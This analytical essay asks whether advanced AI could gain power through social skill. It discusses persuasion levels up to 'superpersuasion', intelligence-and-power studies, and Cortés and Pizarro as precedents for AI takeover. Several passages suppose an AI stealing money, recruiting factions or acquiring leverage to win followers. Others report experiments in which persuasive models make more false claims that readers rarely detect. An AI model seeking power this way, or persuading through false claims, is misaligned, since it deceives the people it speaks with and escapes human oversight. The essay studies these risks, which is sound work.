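In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program best known for imitating a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. A user who typed that she was unhappy might get a question about her unhappiness. ELIZA had no body, life history or understanding, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

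The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used this example in reply to Hosu. He thinks that if people would open up to ELIZA, they would also open up to an advanced AI that had studied ELIZA and had a lot of practice talking to people. He also doubts that human empathy takes as much computation as Hosu believes.

ELIZA is good evidence that people will confide in something that doesn't understand them. But confiding is easy and often pleasant, so it doesn't show that people would make a sacrifice for the program, like lending it money. Experiments can test Byrnes's prediction about future AI with requests that require a sacrifice.

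People also do much of their socializing in writing. Voltaire and Catherine the Great kept up a friendship by letter for 15 years and never met. Fraudsters empty the bank accounts of people who have fallen in love with them by text message, and politicians win support with pamphlets and posts. In *Text is All You Need*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2023) reports that when he meets people he has known only online, they are generally much as their writing suggested, and that a surprising height or accent soon stops mattering. This is only his own experience, and he may mostly have met people whose writing he liked.

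Rao's explanation is that text alone can make us treat something as a person and feel that it treats us as one. He compares a chatbot to the actor David Suchet, who turned himself into Agatha Christie's detective Hercule Poirot using her books and some simple tricks, such as walking with a penny clenched between his buttocks. Rao wrote this soon after Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that some users felt sorry for and couldn't help treating as a person.

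These examples show that readers don't need to see a writer's body. But Voltaire and the fraudsters had bodies and could draw on their experience of love, fear and money. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore accept all these cases and still hold that a writer needs a body. Chatbots are better evidence against that view, although they learned from people who had bodies. Rao himself thinks the fullest kind of AI would need a body, because we know far more than we can say. He thinks the chatbots of early 2023 lacked real doubt, which comes from noticing that the world doesn't match one's words for it.

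Byrnes answers that if AI needs a body, people can train AI systems in robot bodies, and sooner or later someone will. Such a system could also be copied into a simulated body. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a body of some kind is enough, but a weaker one against Dreyfus, who thinks the body must get hungry, feel pain and grow up among people.

### Reading about people and dealing with them

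Another objection would apply even if bodies didn't matter. Language models learn about people mainly by reading, which may teach them to predict what people will do but gives them little practice at changing it. Someone who had read every book about swimming would still have trouble the first time they fell into a lake. Developers would have to hire a great many people for the models to practice on, or find a cheap substitute such as other AI systems. One forum writer expects hiring people to be extremely expensive and the substitutes not to work very well, and so expects even very advanced AI to have rather poor social skills.

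Models do get some practice, because developers reward them for answers that people prefer. But this mostly teaches a model to please someone with a single answer, and doesn't teach it to gain a hostile colleague's support over several months.

The cost depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Suppose one way of arguing changes people's minds 50% of the time and another 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

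$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.51 \times 0.49)}{(0.01)^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

conversations with each. At $15 per conversation, comparing the two would cost about $1.2 million. A large AI company could afford quite a few such comparisons, but not one for every turn of phrase.

However, people already talk to AI companies' models without being paid. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day has 78,000 in about 11 minutes. Only a few will involve anyone changing their mind, but users sometimes write that an answer has convinced them, and a company could train its model to get that response more often. The data would be flawed, because people who say they are convinced may just want to end the conversation, or may vote and spend as they did before.

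There are far fewer examples of longer efforts, such as building an alliance, and their results take months to arrive. So the objection is probably weak for short conversations and stronger for politics. The forum writer also mentions two ways the objection could fail entirely. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or a system might persuade people simply by knowing more facts than they do. Experiments on written persuasion can test the second possibility directly.

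### What ten words can do

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word messages, and Caplan thinks none of them would work. If he is right, being better at searching through them doesn't help. Similarly, a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

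He is very probably right about himself, but his example combines an extreme act with a very short message. Ten words are enough to blackmail someone. An AI system might also talk with someone for months, and it could choose whom to talk to.

An online writer who broadly agrees with Caplan has made the question more precise by dividing persuasive ability, up to and including "superpersuasion", into levels:

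| Level | What the AI could do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Convince you of a well-supported idea, but sell things less well than a good salesman | None, since the writer thinks AI has already got this far |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade you about as well as a relative who really wants something, or the best car salesman in town | It has little to offer in return |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get you to devote your life to a new cause | Famous leaders may have owed more to circumstances than to skill |
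| 4a. Charismatic leader for everyone | Do the same with huge numbers of people, choosing what suits each one | People may not differ enough for this to help much, and humans could restrict its access to them |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem spooky | Hypnosis seems to work only on people who go along with it |
| 5. Total control | Make you do anything your body is capable of, by means of words or sounds | Brains may be too chaotic, and a conversation may carry too little information |

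The writer draws the line after 4a and would be surprised if any higher level were possible. This seems about right for level 5. People can find strange inputs that make an AI model misbehave, but being able to read the model's weights helps them a great deal. Nobody can read the connections in Caplan's brain during a chat.

Level 3 depends on how much charismatic leaders owe to circumstances. Rasputin had great influence over the Tsarina of Russia largely because she was isolated and believed he could heal her son. Other people saw what was happening and murdered him. If circumstances matter this much, a thousand copies of Rasputin wouldn't each gain similar influence over an empire.

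But an AI system wouldn't have to create the right circumstances if it could look for them. A sceptic about superhuman persuasion remarks that, beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Software can do both easily. If only one person in a thousand would respond to an appeal, a system that wrote to a million people would gain about 1,000 followers. Level 4a might therefore require less skill than level 3, at least when it doesn't matter which people become followers.

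The writer doubts that messages tailored to each individual would work much better than messages tailored to about 100 types of people. Researchers can test this by comparing the two. It is harder to test whether an AI could get someone to devote their life to a cause, because no ethics committee would allow the experiment.

### Having something to offer

People often persuade each other by offering something in return. A car salesman can let you drive the car, an employer can pay you, and someone you meet in a bar might go home with you. A mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day partly because he will have to face her if he forgets, whereas he can close the laptop if a chatbot nags him. If exchanges like these account for most human persuasion, an AI with nothing to give won't be very persuasive, even if it talks well.

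An AI system could acquire things to give, though. It could steal money, or earn some if its owner let it keep a share, and it could pay people through a human partner. Companionship and advice are easier to offer, because a chatbot can provide both from the start and at any hour. The writer who drew up the levels thinks an AI's best route to level 3 might be to run a company or a government better than any human could. People would then have good reason to follow its suggestions, even if it had only ordinary charm.

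This reply shows that an AI can gain something to offer people, but only experience can show how much they would do in return for its company or advice. A system that had managed someone's savings well for ten years might need only the words "sell everything" to persuade them, rather than Caplan's ten words.

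## How far mental ability explains success and power among people

To find out how closely intelligence and power usually go together, researchers have compared the test scores of thousands of people with their later jobs, incomes and reputations, since a single case like Trevithick, the brilliant engineer who died poor, can't show what is typical. Nearly all of these studies measured narrow intelligence, because that is what the tests are designed to measure.

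### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Researchers usually report the strength of such a link as a correlation. It is 1 if two quantities rise together perfectly, about 0 if they don't tend to rise or fall together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Researchers measure distance from the average in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and on most IQ tests one standard deviation is 15 points.

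Suppose ability and attainment both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. Someone who is x standard deviations above average in ability will then, on average, be this far above average in attainment:

$$E[\text{attainment} \mid x] = r\,x, \qquad 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$$

About one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or higher, which is at least 4 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between ability and attainment is 0.3, a person with an IQ of 160 is expected to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in attainment, a level that about one person in nine reaches.

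Individuals vary a great deal around this expectation, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The person with an IQ of 160 therefore has about a 3% chance of reaching 3 standard deviations above average in attainment, which is about 35 times the 0.08% chance for someone of average ability.

The formula can also predict ability from attainment. People in the top 1% for attainment are on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for attainment, so with a correlation of 0.3, their expected ability is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for ability. Finding that powerful people are only moderately brighter than everyone else therefore wouldn't show that ability is useless to them.

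### Leaders and their followers

In the meta-analysis *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled the results of 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction, which arises because people in such studies have often already been selected and so are similar in ability. Range restriction can lower a correlation substantially. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 in the whole population, it is only about 0.28 among job candidates who vary half as much in ability.

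Leadership was also more strongly linked to how intelligent people seemed than to their scores on written tests. Seeming clever may win followers, or people who admire a leader may assume the leader is clever.

A leader might also be too clever for the group. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had proposed in 1985. It assumes that people can follow a leader's reasoning only if the leader is no more than one standard deviation above them, and that anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. If z is the leader's distance above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below the leader, influence depends on the share who can follow minus the share who can criticise:

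$$I(z) = [\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)]$$

This is largest where z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. For a group with an average IQ of 106, the best IQ for a leader would be about 124.

Antonakis and his colleagues had 2,905 raters, mostly subordinates, judge 379 middle managers, 171 of whom also took a 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings for good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This is quite close to the prediction, but few managers had very high scores, so the fall is less certain than the rise. Intelligence had no clear link with ratings for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions.

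The raters judged how managers behaved, which can differ from what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of American presidents and historians' ratings of their performance, although the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins. The intelligence scores are estimates because presidents such as Lincoln never took an IQ test, and historians who admire a president may also overestimate his intelligence, so 0.55 could well be too high.

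Simonton's theory also assumes that intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say, because doing so would annoy their followers and make them look unsophisticated to their peers. Without that assumption, the theory implies that more intelligence always helps, though each increase helps less than the last. A politician giving a speech has to choose one level of complexity for the whole crowd, whereas a chatbot can explain the same plan to a professor and a ten-year-old in separate conversations, without either hearing the other's version.

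### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Sweden has unusually good data on people who hold power, because for decades its army tested nearly every young man. The tests were usually taken at 18, so the results can't reflect anything the men learned in office. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these tests to election records. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. If scores follow a bell curve, about one man in five scores higher than the average member of parliament.

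Family background explains only part of the gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and the population. The gap between politicians and their own siblings was 70% as large.

Army psychologists also interviewed the men and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as taking responsibility and coping with stress. Both scores run from 1 to 9, with population averages of 5.1 for the cognitive score and 5.3 for the leadership score. One standard deviation is a little under two points.

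| Group in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

High cognitive ability alone doesn't bring power in Sweden. Members of parliament and the people who run large companies have somewhat lower cognitive scores than economists, but higher leadership scores. The difference isn't large, and doctors do well on both measures. Many doctors presumably prefer medicine to politics.

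*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same army tests for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Adams and her colleagues weighted the three traits by how well they predicted who became a chief executive, which gave the interview 58% of the weight, the cognitive test 31% and height 12%. By these weights, a centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

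The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 95% of men on the traits combined. But more than 100 times as many men with a better combination worked as managers and never ran a large company during the seven-year study. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. The traits also explained only about a tenth of these chief executives' extra pay.

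Founders and heirs who ran family companies had cognitive scores about half a standard deviation below those of chief executives at other companies. We would expect this from Hosu's story of the king's ten sons, since a family has few candidates to choose from. These founders and heirs may make up for their lower scores with connections and an early start in business.

### The dispute about top earners

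Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* and found that average ability rose with income only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it stayed at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), luck and social background probably explain much of who gets to the very top.

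Finland and Norway do not show this plateau. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints their summary. Ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. Some men with high scores earned very little, but men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top. Terviö wrote in an earlier draft on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), that the reason for the difference from Sweden was still unknown. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish results were remarkably similar.

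The two sides disagree about the shape of the curve, but they report similar scores for the highest earners. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings, which is close to the Swedish plateau. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 would produce roughly this result. So in all three countries, the top 1% are clearly brighter than average, but many people with ordinary incomes are just as bright.

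Income is also an imperfect measure of power. The Swedish mayors earned far less than the chief executives of medium-sized companies who had the same scores, although a mayor controls schools, care for the elderly and a local tax.

### Does tested ability bring skill with people?

Premise 2 needs a link between intelligence and the practical skills that bring power. In the Swedish data, cognitive and leadership scores correlate at 0.34, but this is hard to interpret because the psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before the interview, and the army interviewed only men who scored 5 or more. In Finland, where the army used a questionnaire with 218 yes-or-no questions about things like self-confidence, Terviö reports a correlation of 0.41. But confident people aren't always good with others, and self-reported answers may be inaccurate.

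The *Reading the Mind in the Eyes* test comes closer to measuring theory of mind. It shows 36 photographs of the area around the eyes, and the test-taker picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker et al., 2014) pooled studies with more than 3,500 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between test scores and intelligence. Even this may overstate the link between intelligence and social skill, since a person with a small vocabulary might recognise the look but not know the word "despondent".

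By the formula above, someone with an IQ of 160 should score about one standard deviation above average on this test. Such a person would typically be neither socially awkward nor able to read anybody. This counts against the idea that enough book smarts will automatically bring social skill, at least in humans.

### Why these numbers can't settle the matter for superintelligence

All these studies compare people with each other, and people differ from each other in mental ability much less than they differ from mice. Almost nobody in the data is more than 3 standard deviations above average. A superintelligence might be far outside that range, if the scale still applied that far out.

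Two curves can fit the human data about equally well but give opposite predictions for minds far outside the human range. With a correlation of 0.3, a straight line predicts that a mind 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 6 above average in attainment, a level that about one person in a billion reaches. Simonton's formula predicts that the same mind would have no influence at all, because nobody could understand what it said. Neither prediction can be trusted, because the first assumes that the linear trend continues far beyond the data, and the second assumes that a superintelligence can't explain itself.

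The correlation between mental ability and success among humans also depends on how human lives work. A clever child may get into a better school and meet useful people there, and parents can pass on money as well as genes. An AI system has no parents or classmates, so the correlation could be higher or lower for machines, or a single number might not describe it. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, even the tendency for different mental abilities to go together may not hold in a machine.

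These studies still show that intelligence and power are linked among humans, though weakly, and that presidents are probably well above average in intelligence. This evidence counts against both the claim that intelligence obviously brings power because powerful people are intelligent, and the claim that it obviously doesn't because presidents aren't physicists.

### Clever people and clever groups

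People usually gain power by working with others, so what makes a group effective also matters. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave tasks such as visual puzzles, moral judgements and negotiations to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as individuals do across the parts of an IQ test. They called this general ability collective intelligence. It correlated only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence, but 0.26 with their average score on the eyes test. Groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking.

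Bates and Gupta (2017) got a very different result in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, the members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns to speak didn't help. A later analysis by Riedl and colleagues (2021), *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, supports the original finding with data on 1,356 groups. How members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Riedl's study is much larger, but Woolley is one of its authors, so another large study by people with no stake in the idea would help.

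In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel and colleagues (2014) had 68 groups work either face to face or online, where members communicated only by text. The eyes test predicted collective intelligence equally well in both settings. So it apparently measures something more general than reading faces, such as noticing what other people know and want, and this skill also works through text.

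This is modest evidence that social skill doesn't need physical presence. It is weaker evidence that social skill doesn't need a body, because everyone in the online groups had a body and had spent years dealing with people in person.

### Jones on national averages

An extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual. Garett Jones, whose work Patel draws on, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that an extra point in a country's average IQ goes with a gain in income per person about six times as large. If so, most of the benefit of a worker's intelligence goes to other people.

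Jones's most direct evidence that smarter groups cooperate more comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) reviewed decades of these experiments at American universities. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. But students at universities with high scores also differ from others in many other ways, including how rich they are and how likely they are to meet again.

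The national figures have worse problems. Jones relied partly on a collection of average scores by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen. Their 2002 book gave estimates for 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they filled in the rest from neighbouring countries. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) systematically reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. Rebecca Sear (2022) argues that many of the samples in such collections are small and unrepresentative, and that nobody should use the figures to compare countries.

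Jones can answer that scores on international school tests, which use better samples, also correlate with national income. But those tests cover few of the poorest countries, and national income can itself raise children's scores by paying for schools, food and medicine. Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

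Capable colleagues plausibly make each other more productive, but the factor of six is not reliable. Patel's prediction about automated firms doesn't depend on that figure, because copies of a good engineer could outcompete a human company even if national IQ figures were worthless.

### Cortés and Pizarro

A different kind of test comes from conquests in which a few newcomers took power from a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, although his army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

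Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that both cases show small groups can gain vast power within a few years through fairly modest advantages in technology, experience and cunning. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, and had seen earlier conquests in the Caribbean, but in 1520 the Aztecs still drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI system might not need abilities as extreme as Bostrom's superpowers to take over.

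One objection is that disease accounts for much of the Spanish success against the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power. An epidemic may also have killed the previous Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, partly answers this objection. He seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century, and the people there had no special vulnerability to European diseases. But he took a network of ports and trade routes, which is much less than an empire.

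Another objection is that the Spaniards were a small part of the armies that won. The historian Matthew Restall stresses this in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Tens of thousands of local soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought alongside Cortés in the final siege. Pizarro also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

This supports Kokotajlo's argument as much as it weakens it, because a newcomer who can recruit one side of an existing quarrel doesn't need an army. Cortés recruited allies without speaking any local language. At first he relied on two interpreters: a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons of their own to join him and probably thought they were using him. A political party or a government might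 make the same mistake with an AI system that promised to defeat its rivals.

The third objection is that the conquerors depended on support from home. Their weapons, ships and reinforcements came from a European society of millions, and they also needed its approval. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, so he wrote long letters to the king to justify himself. The crown later sent a viceroy to govern Mexico, and Cortés spent his last years in Spain, petitioning for what he thought he was owed. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Most of the lasting power went to the Spanish state, so these cases fit the view that power comes from organisation fairly well. The closest AI parallel might be a system that wins a great deal of power for the company that owns it.

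None of this depended on the Spaniards being more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, and there is no reason to think they were. They had knowledge and equipment that their society had built up over centuries, as Bob does in Grace's example. The conquests are therefore evidence about premise 3, that certain advantages are enough for dominance, but they provide very little evidence about premise 2.

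Cortés and Pizarro are also famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of the expedition's overland party are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, took some 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539, with the same sort of weapons and more experience. He seized one local chief after another but found no emperor whose capture would give him a whole country, and he died of a fever three years later. An AI system's chances of gaining power might similarly depend on how much power people had concentrated in one place before it arrived.

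## Whether AI can change people's minds through text

Cortés recruited his allies by talking to them through interpreters. An AI system that could win people over in writing could recruit in almost any language. Written persuasion is one of the easier social skills to test, because an experimenter can ask people what they think before and after a conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In four experiments, the AI models and their human competitors tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their plans for each experiment before collecting the data.

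### Debaters, canvassers and £1,000 prizes

In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated how much they agreed with a stance on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the stance again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The effects below are the differences, in percentage points (pp), between the persuaded groups and the control group.

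| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, and about £8 per conversation depending on how they compared with the AI | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, similar prizes and bonuses, and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
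| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the same prizes, and the topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten stances, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. They did no better than the best amateurs from the tournament, perhaps because canvassers normally talk to people instead of typing.

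The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of humans did. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

Averages like these could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate for a human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls unusual scores towards the group's average, which makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

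In the fourth experiment, eighteen of the canvassers, who raise money for a living, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus they had received for taking part. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave were more generous.

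The experiments ended in May 2026, so they don't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may be even more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians could also do better than the people they tested.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to learn from the AI that had beaten them. For eight hours they could practise against it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

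Limiting the AI's speed and message length made a much bigger difference. The debaters had originally written about 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written about 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds before replying, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

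The AI's main advantage therefore seems to have been the amount of information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. We don't know why more claims help. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular reader. Readers might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents.

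The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims themselves, since slowing the AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of facts in them. The coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI did with 12. The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim, and may have lost mainly because they couldn't type fast enough.

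The chat program added to the human persuaders' disadvantage because it didn't let anyone paste in text and kept the persuaders from typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs might be considerably harder for an AI to beat.

### Whether this counts as social skill

The forum writer who expected AI to have rather poor social skills acknowledged that it might still persuade people just by knowing more facts than they do. That seems to be mostly how it persuaded people here.

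An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), supports this reading. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In some conversations the model had information about the person, such as their age, their party and the reasons they had given for their opinion. This information made the conversations more persuasive by only 0.43 points on average. If the models had worked by understanding each person, we would expect personal details to help more. The result also supports the online writer who doubted that messages tailored to each individual would work much better than messages for broad types of people.

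The *Science* study also compared eight instructions for persuading people. Telling the models to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that seem to require more social skill did worse than the simple instruction. One was reframing the issue in terms of the other person's moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks open questions, listens without judging and swaps personal stories.

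Stories, shared values and careful listening helped human persuaders no more than they helped the models. In 71% of the human conversations in the 2026 experiments, the persuaders said they had relied more on these methods than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Social skill may therefore not help humans or models much in a 15-minute typed conversation with a stranger about public policy. If so, doing better than others at this task is weak evidence of social skill.

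Outside politics, too, language models seem to rely heavily on reasons. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared the advice five models gave in simulated everyday conversations with popular replies on the discussion site Reddit. The models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies, and the humans in 23%. The humans appealed more often to fear and other negative emotions. They also sometimes used threats, time pressure or rules about what people ought to do, which the models rarely or never used. This may be because developers train models to avoid such methods, or because models have little to threaten people with.

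The best evidence on the other side comes from the donation experiment, in which people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings deserve some weight, because seeming to care is a large part of getting on with people. However, people also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

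A long reply can also seem caring. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI in the second experiment, people felt less understood by it, although they found it more human. If you tell two friends you're worried about your job, the one who writes back three careful paragraphs will probably seem kinder than the one who sends six words, though the first may just type faster.

These experiments show that AI can persuade people, which is one use of social competence, but they show much less about how well it understands them. For some kinds of influence this hardly matters, since a voter persuaded by 37 facts has changed her mind whether or not the AI understood her. Understanding matters more when the other person already knows the facts. A party leader deciding whether to leave a coalition has probably heard all the arguments, so someone who wants to keep him in it has to work out what he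 is afraid of.

### Facts that need not be true

The *Science* study also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them more accurate than not. But whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, offers a likely explanation: a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

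In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims persuaded people about equally well. People could also hardly tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. The line is hard to draw when someone receives 37 claims in 15 minutes, because they could check each one in principle but hardly anyone would.

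False claims reduce an AI's persuasiveness more when people can recognise them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. On each question, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to be persuasive argued for the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans. The gap was larger for wrong answers, which people accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% of the time from humans.

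But Claude's influence wore off. It started about 13 points ahead of the humans' and fell by about a point with each question, while theirs did not fall. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude only 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Humans who argued for an answer that people knew was wrong did not lose influence this way. Whatever the reason, an AI system that lied about things people could check would probably lose its influence fairly quickly.

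### Why other studies get different results

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies and found practically no difference between AI and humans in how persuasive they were. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which could easily be chance.

The 12 comparisons were very different from the later experiments, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old models. In seven, people read a single message instead of having a conversation, and in five of those seven the message was under 200 words. An AI can't fit many facts into 200 words, so if its main advantage is the volume of facts it presents, we should expect roughly a tie, like the one between the slowed AI and the coached debaters. When Hölbling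 and colleagues took several differences between the studies into account at once, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for this kind of analysis.

In the *Science* study, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. Some of that gain could come from answering people's objections, but the conversations presumably also contained far more text.

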